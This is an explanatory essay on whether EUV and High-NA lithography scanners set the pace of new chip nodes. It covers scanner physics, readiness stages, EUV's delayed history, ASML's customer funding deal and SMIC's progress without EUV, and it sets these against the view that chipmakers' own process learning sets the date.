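# Whether lithography tool development sets the pace of new semiconductor nodes

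## How a lithography scanner works and when it counts as ready

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that puts a circuit pattern onto a wafer, the thin disc of silicon that a factory later cuts into chips. The machine that does this is a scanner. It shines light on a mask, which holds the master copy of the pattern, and projects a reduced image onto one small area of the wafer, or field, at a time. It exposes each field by moving the mask and wafer through a narrow band of light.

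Every few years chipmakers introduce a new generation of manufacturing process, called a node, with denser circuits than the last. Denser circuits need finer lines, which have mostly come from better scanners. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML of the Netherlands makes all the commercial ones, and the technology took about three decades to get from first experiments into factories. People disagree about whether scanners therefore set the industry's pace, because a new node also takes years of work inside the chipmaker's own factory (the fab), and the chipmaker has to decide that the new machine is worth its price. Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) puts that price at roughly $400 million for the latest type.

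### One layer, from light to etch

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers, and the fab builds each one in much the same way. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists seven steps. A machine deposits a film of material on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. The scanner prints the pattern. Baking and developing then fix the pattern in the resist and wash away part of the resist. Reactive gases etch away the film where the resist no longer covers it. Sometimes the fab bombards the wafer with ions to tune the silicon's electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist. A finished wafer can take six months.

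An EUV scanner makes its light from molten tin. *Report from the Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Lithography Working Group Meeting* (Rasmussen, Wilthan and Simonds, 2023) describes a generator that shoots more than three million tin droplets a minute into a vacuum chamber, each 27 micrometres across. A carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice, first to shape it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). A curved mirror collects the light and sends it on.

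Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the scanner must keep the whole light path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers. The mirrors are so smooth that, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, if one were the size of Germany, its tallest mountain would be one millimetre high. Even so, every reflection loses some light. If each mirror reflected 70 percent of the light that reached it, ten in a row would pass on less than 3 percent. Rasmussen and colleagues put the source's output at thousands of watts, of which only a small fraction reaches the mask.

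The EUV mask is a mirror too, with the circuit pattern on its surface. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern, fourfold in the standard design, and focus it on the resist. A stage beneath them moves the wafer and places it to within a quarter of a nanometre, checking and correcting its position 20,000 times a second.

Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 248 or 193 nm. They have the same basic design, but with a laser as the source, glass lenses, and a mask that lets light through. DUV machines still print most layers. The most capable of them, immersion scanners, keep a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which lets the optics focus a wider cone of light than they could in air.

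### Who makes what

ASML is mainly an integrator. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that the company makes only about 15 percent of an EUV scanner itself and relies on some 5,000 suppliers for the rest. ASML discloses little about who they are, so VerWey pieced together a list. The following table shows the main names from it.

| Part or material | Makers |
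|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Laser for the light source | Cymer (US, owned by ASML), TRUMPF (Germany) |
| Vessel for the light source | VDL (Netherlands) |
| Mask blanks | AGC, Hoya (Japan) |
| Mask-writing machines | IMS Nanofabrication (Austria), NuFlare, JEOL (Japan) |
| Mask inspection | Lasertec (Japan), KLA (US) |
| Pellicles (films that keep dust off the mask) | ASML, Teledyne DALSA (Canada), S&S Tech (South Korea) |
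| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan), Inpria (US, owned by JSR), DuPont, Lam Research (US) |
| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan), Lam Research (US) |

Most of the rows from mask blanks downward list things outside the scanner. A scanner can work perfectly and still print nothing useful if the resist or the mask is poor. The few customers at the leading edge are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel in the United States. Many of them try out new equipment with imec, a research centre in Belgium.

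### Why one exposure runs out

Physics limits how fine a pattern a scanner can print in one go, and the limit fits in one line:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The densest patterns on a chip are rows of parallel lines. Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and half-pitch is half that distance, about the width of a line. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k1 combines everything else about the process. Engineers lower it by shaping the illumination and by distorting the mask pattern in advance so that it prints correctly on the wafer. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* calls the second method optical proximity correction.

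ASML puts the physical lower limit of k1 at 0.25. The limit comes from diffraction. A row of lines splits light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The optics must collect at least two of these beams to form an image of the lines. If the light comes in at an angle, two beams can just fit through opposite edges of the optics when the pitch equals the wavelength divided by twice the NA, which makes the half-pitch 0.25 × wavelength / NA. If the lines are any finer, only one beam gets through, and it produces an even grey instead of an image of the lines.

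Here is the formula applied to the three kinds of scanner discussed below. "Low-NA" EUV scanners have a numerical aperture of 0.33, and the newer High-NA scanners have one of 0.55.

| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | ASML's rated resolution | k1 that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
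| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

The 38 nm figure comes from ASML's product description *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, and the 8 nm figure comes from its product description for the High-NA machine, *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*.

By 2007, immersion scanners were less than a nanometre from their resolution limit. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) describes one with an NA of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm. Immersion scanners have the same NA today, but ASML has since increased their speed from 131 wafers an hour to 330 and improved how accurately they align one layer with another.

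*Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, from the newsletter morethanmoore (2026), cites an imec roadmap in which the pitch of the finest metal wiring falls from about 40 nm at the N7 node to about 21 nm at N2. The half-pitches are therefore about 20 nm and 10.5 nm. A single low-NA EUV exposure can print N7's wiring, but a single immersion exposure cannot. N2's half-pitch is just above the low-NA machine's theoretical limit but below the 13 nm it can print in practice, so printing that wiring in one exposure requires a High-NA machine.

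The limit on k1 applies to a single exposure, so chipmakers can achieve a finer pitch by adding steps, which is called multi-patterning. One version splits the lines between two masks, prints every other line, and then prints the missing ones in the gaps. Each exposure prints at twice the final pitch, so immersion can produce a 40 nm pitch from two exposures at 80 nm. Another version prints a loose row of lines once, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line, and removes the line itself, leaving two narrow lines. Both versions need extra masks or extra deposition and etching, which add time and chances for defects. Real wiring also needs cuts in the lines, and these often need exposures of their own. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) estimates that one EUV exposure replaces three or four rounds of patterning at a 7 nm node.

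If a new scanner is late, a chipmaker can often go ahead with the old one, though doing so has drawbacks.

### The numbers that make a scanner useful

A scanner with excellent resolution can still be useless in a factory if its overlay is poor. Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it, and the specification for the High-NA production machine is 0.7 nm. Overlay matters even more with multi-patterning, because neighbouring lines in the same layer come from different exposures, so an alignment error makes the gaps between them uneven.

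Throughput is the number of wafers a scanner exposes per hour, and it means little without the dose, the amount of light energy that each square centimetre of resist receives. Finer features tend to need a higher dose, so the scanner must spend longer on each field. ASML rates its current low-NA scanner at 220 wafers an hour and its High-NA scanner at 175, but at different doses. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* gives the low-NA figure at 30 millijoules per square centimetre, while the High-NA description uses 50. Multiplying each rate by its dose shows that the High-NA machine puts about a third more light on wafers in an hour.

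Availability is the share of time in which a scanner can run production wafers. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that high-NA machines were at 84 percent in July 2026, and that ASML was aiming for 90 percent in the last quarter of the year and 93 percent in the longer run. ASML is also trying to eliminate unusually long stoppages, which an average doesn't show. A fab can plan around a machine that stops for an hour every day, but a two-week stoppage holds up every wafer in the queue.

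### What a node name means

A node name such as N2 or 18A is a brand for a package of changes, and each company picks its own. The names look like measurements (18A suggests 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm) and once had some relation to a feature on the chip, but they now have none. The finest metal lines in N2 are about 10 nm wide. Between N7 and N2, the number in the name shrank by a factor of 3.5, while the metal pitch shrank by a factor of 1.9.

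Much of what goes into a new node has nothing to do with lithography. Lapedus notes in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that Intel's 18A combines two big changes, a gate-all-around transistor and backside power delivery. In a gate-all-around transistor, the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring to the underside of the silicon. Each would be a large project even if the scanners never changed. A node also needs new materials, with deposition and etching recipes to match, and then it needs yield, meaning that enough of the chips on each wafer work.

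A node can use more than one generation of scanner. Intel designed 18A for low-NA EUV with multi-patterning and later added High-NA EUV on a few layers. According to morethanmoore, 18A would have been fine without High-NA, and Intel used it there to gain experience before a later node that needs it more.

### When is a scanner ready?

A new type of scanner passes through roughly seven stages on its way into production. Companies use different names for the stages, which can overlap.

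1. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers show that the physics works, on a small patch and at any speed.
2. A demo tool is a complete scanner that prints whole wafers at a research centre. ASML's early EUV machines at imec, from 2006 on, were of this kind, and they were slow and broke down often.
3. Chipmakers use a pre-production tool to develop their processes. For High-NA this was the EXE:5000.
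4. A production tool is one that the supplier has designed and specified for volume work, like the EXE:5200B, its successor.
5. At customer acceptance, the chipmaker checks that the delivered machine meets the contract.
6. In qualification, the chipmaker tests whether the machine makes good product, reliably, on real layers.
7. High-volume manufacturing is the production of chips for sale at scale.

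People use "ready" for any of the last four, and the High-NA programme supplies an example of each. ASML shipped the first EXE:5200B in April 2025 and described it as ready for use in high-volume manufacturing. Intel completed acceptance testing that December. van Gerven (2025), in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*, explains that this is a formal check of performance, accuracy and throughput under fab-like conditions, and gives the required rate as 175 wafers an hour. (His article of September 2026 has the machine reaching 135 in acceptance testing. Neither article states the dose, so the figures may not be in conflict.)

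An accepted machine may still be unsuitable for production tests because it can be down for long periods while engineers adjust or repair it, as van Gerven (2026) points out in *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*. A chipmaker can't qualify a process on a machine that is often unavailable. By February 2026, availability had reached about 80 percent, and ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, told Reuters that the machines were ready for manufacturers. The same Reuters story said that chipmakers would need two to three years of testing and development to bring them into production. These statements are compatible because Pieters was talking about the machine itself, and chipmakers need the two to three years to develop the process around it.

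Then in July, well before those years were up, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had entered high-volume manufacturing with High-NA. The announcement covers certain layers of some of Intel's laptop processors. Intel has "dual-qualified" those layers, meaning it can print them on either generation of EUV scanner with matching yields. This is good evidence that the machine can make commercial chips, but much weaker evidence that any product depends on it, since Intel could have shipped the same chips without it. A few weeks earlier, van Gerven's *High-NA tool* (2026) had still put volume manufacturing a year or two away, with processes yet to be fine-tuned for yield.

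Other chipmakers expect to adopt High-NA later. Samsung plans to use it for volume production of memory by 2028, SK Hynix is aiming for the same year, and TSMC has said 2030, as Nellis reported for Reuters in September 2026. So High-NA could count as "ready" anywhere from April 2025 to 2030, depending on the stage and the customer.

It is also debatable when the older EUV generation was ready. VerWey dates the first "allegedly" production-ready EUV scanners to 2013 and the first devices with EUV-made chips to 2019. If the scanners were ready in 2013, the six-year delay was on the chipmakers' side, but if a scanner counts as ready only once it runs fast enough, day after day, the chipmakers spent much of that time waiting for the machine.

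### What it means to set the pace

A family wants to drive to the beach. The car is packed by 8:00, the mother is ready at 8:10, and the son finds his shoes at 8:40, when they leave. The shoes are the pacing constraint because the family would have left ten minutes earlier if he had found them ten minutes earlier. Packing the car was just as necessary, but it had forty minutes of slack, so finishing it sooner would have changed nothing.

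The pacing constraint on a node is the input whose earlier arrival, with all else unchanged, would have brought the node forward. Scanners are necessary to make chips, but that doesn't show that they set the pace. The constraint can also move, because getting one input sooner helps only until the node is waiting for another. The order in which inputs are finished can mislead too, since the people working on the last one may have taken longer because they expected a delay elsewhere. Chipmakers plan their nodes around the dates they expect from ASML, so even when a scanner arrives on time, its expected delivery date may have set the node's timetable years before.

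There are three main views on what has limited the pace of new nodes. The first is that a node arrives when a scanner can print its critical layers at production speed, so an earlier scanner would have meant an earlier node. The second is that the chipmaker's own learning sets the date, because getting a process to run and raising its yield takes years, longer than any wait for the scanner. The third is that cost and the wider supply chain matter most, so chipmakers adopt a scanner when it beats the alternatives on price and the masks and resists it needs are available. Huang (2026) takes this third view of the current state of High-NA in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*.

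## The case that the scanner sets the date

People who think scanners set the date of new nodes argue that denser nodes need finer features, which eventually require a scanner with a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture. Only one company makes such scanners, and it takes far longer to develop a new type than a chipmaker takes to develop a node. On this view, once the existing scanner can't print fine enough features, the next node has to wait for the new scanner, however well prepared the chipmaker is.

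Multi-patterning lets a chipmaker go past the limit of a single exposure, so not every node needs a new scanner. The first step of the argument must therefore be that multi-patterning gets harder with each node, until the chips cost too much or too few of them work. According to an ASML estimate cited by VerWey, a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV.

ASML has been the only supplier of EUV scanners since 2011, when Nikon gave up on the technology. Canon had left by 2009. A chipmaker therefore can't order elsewhere if ASML is late, and it may have to queue even after the machine works. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on ASML's own website, reports that the company was then trying to raise its output of EUV scanners from 40 to about 60 a year, and that the hardest part was getting its suppliers to deliver enough.

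Lithography technology can take much longer to develop than the interval between nodes. In the 2000s Intel aimed to bring out a new node every two years. EUV took 22 years, from the founding of the main American consortium in 1997 to the first products in 2019, which is too long for anyone to time the project to suit a particular node.

A new scanner also has to be ready well before the node that uses it. The chipmaker fixes the node's design rules, the smallest sizes and spacings that circuit designers may use, years before production, and these depend on the scanner. Fudzilla's *Intel about to miss the boat on EUV* reports an example from Sam Sivakumar, Intel's director of lithography. Intel hoped to use EUV for its 10 nm node in the second half of 2015. Sivakumar thought this was still possible if production-worthy machines shipped by the second half of 2012, but even then the schedule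 would be tight, because Intel was already defining the rules. If the scanner is a few months too late, the chipmaker designs the node around the old machine and uses the new one for the following node, or delays the node if the old machine can't do the job.

### How EUV reached the factory

In the mid-1980s chipmakers still printed chips using mercury lamps. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, wanted to use X-rays but knew of no suitable lens or mirror to focus them. Then he found a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee about mirrors made of many thin layers, which reflect light with wavelengths of 10 to 100 nm. He used mirrors of this kind to project the first EUV images and presented them in 1986. His audience was "highly skeptical", he recalls in *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by SPIE, the international optics society. Bell Labs also met doubt that year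 when it proposed similar research to the US government. According to VerWey, the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres (100 nm), which is ten times the width of the finest wires today.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California proposed a complete EUV system in 1988. By the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories and Bell Labs had demonstrated one that made its light from a laser-heated plasma, as today's machines do. Intel began to fund its own research in 1992 because it worried that the 193 nm laser, then still in development, might be as far as DUV could go. According to SPIE's profile, Intel's research director, John Carruthers, proposed a billion-dollar bet on EUV. Andy Grove, the chief executive, pounded the table in anger but agreed because Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, saw no alternative.

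The US Department of Energy stopped funding the laboratories' EUV work in the mid-1990s. Intel used its own money to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it led the founding of EUV LLC, a consortium of companies that paid for all the EUV work at three national laboratories. Motorola, AMD, Micron, Infineon and IBM all eventually joined. Works in Progress puts the consortium's spending at more than $270 million over six years. Also in 1997, a task force of SEMATECH, the American industry's research body, ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to DUV, behind X-ray, electron and ion methods.

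ASML joined the EUV LLC consortium in 1999, after promising to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55 percent of its components there. The US government kept out Nikon and Canon, the two biggest lithography companies of the mid-1990s, because it feared that Japan would dominate the industry. The consortium's former head later wrote that their exclusion had prevented a competitive market in EUV machines. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography tools. EUV LLC built a prototype, the Engineering Test Stand, and closed in 2004.

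Two years later ASML shipped its first demo tools to imec in Belgium and to a research college in Albany, New York. The college used its machine in 2008 to make the first full-field EUV test chips. In 2010 a pre-production scanner, the NXE:3100, went to a Samsung research centre in South Korea and produced its first light on Christmas Eve.

Progress was then very slow. ASML (2012) reported in October 2012 that the six machines of this type had exposed a little over 23,000 wafers at customers' sites. At 125 wafers an hour, the rate ASML later reached in factories, a single scanner would expose that many in about eight days. ASML was satisfied with the overlay and the images, but the light source kept productivity low.

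The successor, the NXE:3300, shipped in 2013 as the first production system, but it was still not productive enough for a factory. TSMC was under pressure from Apple, its largest customer, for better chips, and its engineers worked with ASML's to get the machines to expose 500 wafers a day for a month, an average of only 21 an hour. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* treats a later model, the NXE:3400B of 2017, as the first scanner for high-volume production. Samsung and TSMC put it into commercial use in 2019, when Samsung's Galaxy Note10 became the first product with an EUV-made chip.

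By that reckoning, chipmakers waited eleven years after the first demo tools for a suitable machine, then needed two more years once they had it. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, divides the blame more evenly. He told Hofman that ASML struggled to reach the productivity its customers needed to make EUV affordable, and that the customers took one or two nodes to learn how to use it. The two delays are hard to separate because engineers learn a process by running wafers through it, and they learn slowly when six machines take nearly two years to expose 23,000 wafers.

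### What the customers paid for

In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers to fund its research and buy its shares. Under terms published in July, Intel committed EUR 829 million to research and development and agreed to buy up to 15 percent of the company (ASML, 2012). TSMC and Samsung followed, and when the programme closed in August, the three had committed EUR 1.38 billion to research over five years and EUR 3.85 billion for a 23 percent stake (ASML, 2012).

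At most about EUR 830 million of this money was for EUV, mainly for the generation after the one that ASML was about to ship. ASML passed all the money from the shares on to its other shareholders, so only the EUR 1.38 billion paid for development. Of that, EUR 553 million was for machines that could handle wafers 450 mm across instead of 300.

Still, the deal is decent evidence that chipmakers felt held up. Eric Meurice, then ASML's chief executive, said that every chipmaker would have unrestricted access to the results, so Intel was helping to pay for machines that its competitors could also buy. It would have had little reason to do that if it thought the scanners would arrive soon enough anyway. But Intel put twice as much into larger wafers as into EUV (EUR 553 million against 277 million). Larger wafers don't improve resolution, but they would let a factory make about twice as many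 chips for a fraction of the cost of a second factory. This suggests that Intel cared at least as much about cost as about finer features.

### The missed dates

Supporters of the scanner view can also point to a series of missed dates for EUV. Intel (2004) announced that it would use EUV for high-volume manufacturing in 2009, with its 32 nm process. The industry's official roadmap gave 2013, according to InternetNews' *Intel Puts Chipmaking Technique on the Fast Track*. At a workshop in 2019, Benschop admitted that he had once promised volume production for 2006.

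The table compares these dates with the actual ones. For promises of volume production, the actual date is that of the first products from any chipmaker, and for promises of a machine, it is that of ASML's first production system.

| Who and when | Forecast or promise | Due | Actual | Years late | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry roadmap, mid-1990s | A new lithography technology, needed for volume production | 2005 | 2019 | 14 | VerWey |
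| EUV LLC, late 1990s | A fab-ready system "on the floor" | 2004 | 2013 | 9 | VerWey |
| Benschop, ASML | Volume production | 2006 | 2019 | 13 | Hofman |
| Industry roadmap, 2003 | Volume production | 2013 | 2019 | 6 | InternetNews |
| Intel, 2004 | Volume production at 32 nm | 2009 | 2019 | 10 | Intel |
| ASML, Nikon and Canon, mid-2000s | Production-ready tools | 2009 | 2013 (ASML only) | 4 | VerWey |
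| Intel, before mid-2012 | Production at 10 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 | Fudzilla |

For more than a decade, people usually expected EUV to be ready in about five years, and the node it was meant for kept changing. In the late 1990s they expected it at 65 nm, according to Nanowerk (2014). Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* lists the next targets as 45 nm, then 28 nm, then 16 or 14 nm. EUV went into production at 7 nm.

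This shows that the machine was very late, but not that the nodes were. Intel, for example, had said that its 32 nm process would use EUV. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel fellow gunshy about EUV future* describes a talk Sivakumar gave shortly before the first 32 nm chips came out. He was hedging on EUV, but Intel was still releasing 32 nm that year and planning 22 nm for 2011 and 15 nm for 2013. Chipmakers had found ways to extend DUV to newer nodes.

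Some of the delay may have happened because nobody needed the machine yet. VerWey notes that the success of DUV made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. When ASML began to build its prototype in 2001, it assigned only a small team with modest resources, which suggests it did not expect the whole industry to stall without the machine.

The record from about 2010 onwards is better evidence. By then ASML had committed to EUV, its customers were helping to pay, and the machine was still too slow. Customers compared ASML's old promises for the light source with the results, and Benschop says they "practically crucified us" at one SPIE conference.

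The price rose along with the delays. In 2001 ASML and Nikon were taking orders at $15 million to $20 million per machine. The pre-production system of 2010 cost $120 million, at least six times as much, and SPIE's profile gives $150 million for the low-NA production machines that followed. (VerWey's figure for 2023 is $350 million, but that is close to the price of a High-NA machine.) Development costs also rose, which VerWey gives as Nikon's reason for leaving in 2011. ASML's monopoly is therefore partly a result of how long and expensive the development was, since few companies would spend two decades on a product before earning anything from it.

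### SMIC, a chipmaker without EUV

If DUV can be extended far enough, a chipmaker that never gets an EUV scanner should be able to keep up with the others, at some extra cost. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has had to work without one. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to China, and according to AI Futures Project none has entered the country since. China's own effort to build one has produced only a prototype. SMIC does have ASML's immersion scanners and skilled engineers. Its chief executive, Liang Mong Song, used to work at TSMC and Samsung and brought others with him.

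SMIC's most important customer for advanced chips is Huawei. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV node, N7+, and one of the first two customers for N5. US export controls cut it off from TSMC in late 2020. Three years later it returned with phone chips made by SMIC.

SMIC has made limited progress since then. It was shipping its first 7 nm process, N+1, by 2022, about four years after TSMC reached 7 nm. N+2 followed in 2023. The current process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes it as a scaled-down version of the 7 nm process, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm. TSMC went from 7 nm in 2018 to 5 nm in 2020 and is now making chips at 2 nm.

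Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Kirin 9030, which is made on N+3, and compared it with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a refinement of 7 nm that uses some EUV. N+3 is slightly denser. Its finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 40 nm on N6 and even the 36 nm in the laptop chips Intel makes on 18A.

SMIC needs extra steps because of this. An immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch of 76 nm, and doubling the lines with deposited film reduces the pitch to 38 nm, exactly that of N+3's second layer of wiring. The first layer is finer, so SMIC has to double the lines twice, which is called quadruple patterning. TSMC needs only double patterning for the corresponding layer of N6. Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 to be more expensive and less mature than N6, though they give no cost per wafer.

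They also estimate how far SMIC could go without EUV. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical processes.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Method |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | DUV and some EUV |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | DUV, with quadruple patterning for the finest wires |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 137.8 | DUV, with quadruple patterning on more layers |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 163.6 | DUV, with power wiring on the back of the wafer |

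N+4 would match TSMC's N5, and N+5 would match the faster and less dense version of Intel's 18A, so there is no sharp physical limit at 7 nm. Each of the changes is plausible on its own, but Ahmad and Wagner think that together they make a harder step than the last one, with less room for error.

The yield of N+3 isn't public. TechInsights warned of yield problems, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* explains why they would probably occur in the fine wiring. Several patterning steps have to line up very precisely, and yield can collapse once alignment errors exceed what the design tolerates. AI Futures Project reports that SMIC has been trying to make 5 nm chips but has apparently not reached a viable yield.

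SMIC's 7 nm output is also limited, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that this is a more immediate obstacle to China's AI chips than the ability to design them. Multi-patterning probably reduces output further, because a scanner that has to expose a layer several times finishes fewer wafers in a day.

The chips are behind too. In July 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) described progress in density but a large gap in efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power processor core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. They attribute part of that gap to Huawei's designs, so it doesn't measure the manufacturing process alone.

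Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, reported in October for the state-run Global Times that the Kirin 9050 Pro chip in Huawei's top new phone relies on "logic folding", which shortens the paths that signals travel, and not on smaller transistors. Logic folding means stacking layers of logic, and Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that a teardown confirmed the stacked design. Stacking can make a better chip, but each layer still needs a process to print it. Huawei hopes to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, counting all the layers. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a stacked AMD chip made by TSMC, counted the same way, would reach 460 million in 2026.

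### Is it the scanner that holds SMIC back?

SMIC lacks more than EUV scanners. AI Futures Project points out that export controls also cover advanced machines for deposition, etching and measurement. SMIC is also younger and much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. Huawei can't use the leading American chip-design software. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of basic circuit blocks in the Kirin 9030, whereas N6 offers a dense set and a fast one, and they suspect that SMIC's small customer base and weaker design tools explain this. Any of these handicaps could slow a chipmaker even if it had all the scanners it needed.

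One way to separate them is to look at when SMIC fell further behind. It was about four years behind TSMC at 7 nm, which TSMC first made without EUV. If inexperience had kept it four years behind, it would have had a 5 nm process in 2024. In December 2026 it still has none in volume production, so the gap has grown to more than six years at the node for which TSMC relied on EUV. This fits the scanner view well, but the United States and its allies were tightening the other controls over the same years, so the timing would look much the same if etching or measuring tools were the real problem.

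Transistors in these processes have fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current, and making good ones takes skilled etching. Ahmad and Wagner found SMIC's fins taller, narrower and less rounded than those of N6, all of which is desirable. The problems were in the finest wiring, where the trenches for the copper narrow towards the bottom more than in the layers above. So SMIC seems able to etch well, and its difficulties appear where the old scanner is least adequate on its own. But the evidence is limited to a few cross-sections of chips that passed SMIC's tests, and doesn't cover the ones that failed.

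The ideal comparison would be a chipmaker with TSMC's experience and every tool except EUV, but none exists. TSMC might have managed 5 nm with DUV alone at a higher cost, but by 2020 it had no reason to try.

SMIC also never received EUV scanners, while the dispute over nodes is mostly about scanners that arrived late. If ASML could deliver EUV machines to SMIC tomorrow, SMIC would not be selling 5 nm chips next year, because it would first have to learn to use the machines. According to Benschop, even Samsung and TSMC needed a node or two to do that.

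## The case that the chipmaker's own learning sets the date

Until 2019 no chipmaker sold chips made with EUV, but the leading ones kept bringing out new nodes. In *22nm node imaging and beyond*, van Setten, Mouraille and colleagues (2010) weighed using EUV for the 22 nm node against stretching the previous node's immersion process, and asked when EUV would take over. Intel began making 22 nm chips with immersion in 2011.

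People who think the chipmaker's own learning sets the date point out that getting a process to run and raising its yield takes years even with every machine in place. AI Futures Project dates the first immersion scanner capable of 7 nm work to 2015, but TSMC didn't reach volume production at 7 nm until 2018. (TSMC also brought out a 10 nm node in between, so it can't have spent all three years on 7 nm.) If the new scanner is late, they argue, the chipmaker gets more out of the old one, and the date depends on how quickly it learns to do that.

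### The limit that kept moving

Predictions that optical lithography was about to reach its limits are much older than EUV. Rebecca Henderson collected them in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), as part of a study for which she interviewed more than a hundred people in the lithography business.

In 1977 experts calculated the resolution limit of optical lithography with the formula engineers still use, k1 × wavelength / NA. They took k1 to be 1.0 and the largest practical NA to be about 0.167, and they doubted that anyone could use light with a wavelength much below 240 nm. Those values give a limit of about 1,440 nm.

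The figure for NA came partly from depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, as a margin for error. With k1 at 1.0, dividing depth of focus by resolution gives 0.5 / NA, which equals 3 when NA is 0.167. A lens with a higher NA would print finer lines, but the fab would struggle to keep them in focus.

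Most of these assumptions failed within about ten years. The machines of 1977 focused light with mirrors, which were hard to build with a larger NA. Toolmakers switched to glass lenses, which Nikon and Canon improved faster than anyone had expected. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the resolution, which allowed an NA of up to 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control brought k1 down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research. By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 200 nm, which implied that a successor would take over within three or four years at the industry's rate of progress. Immersion scanners now print 38 nm lines in a single exposure.

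This hurt the rival technologies. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nm, but by 1994 an X-ray machine had to print features of about 100 nm to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. EUV's target similarly slipped from node to node. VerWey writes that the limits of DUV were well understood as early as the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with Henderson's record.

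Her study is good evidence that the industry didn't need a new kind of scanner when it thought it did, but weaker evidence that scanners didn't matter, because improving the lenses was itself scanner development. Today's limit is also firmer than the old ones. The experts of 1977 guessed that k1 would stay near 1.0, whereas the floor of 0.25 for a single immersion exposure follows from diffraction, so skill can't lower it. Chipmakers got past it by using multiple exposures.

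### Getting four lines out of one

The simplest kind of multi-patterning, litho-etch-litho-etch, prints alternate lines in separate exposures. Adding a third exposure and etch makes it triple patterning. Designers can draw almost any shape this way, but the method needs very good overlay.

Self-aligned double patterning, which keeps only the film on the two sides of each printed line, is less demanding. The film's thickness sets the width of the thin walls that remain, and their position doesn't depend on aligning a second exposure.

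Repeating the process gives self-aligned quadruple patterning. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018) describes how Intel uses it for the fins of its 10 nm transistors. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 136 nm, and the first set of walls has a pitch of 68 nm. Intel etches this pattern into a second sacrificial layer, then coats the resulting lines to leave another set of walls at 34 nm.

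Printing is the easy step here, since 136 nm is nearly twice the finest pitch that an immersion scanner can print. Deposition and etching then shrink the pitch, and the chipmaker has to get those steps right. This is probably the best technical argument that the chipmaker's own learning sets the date.

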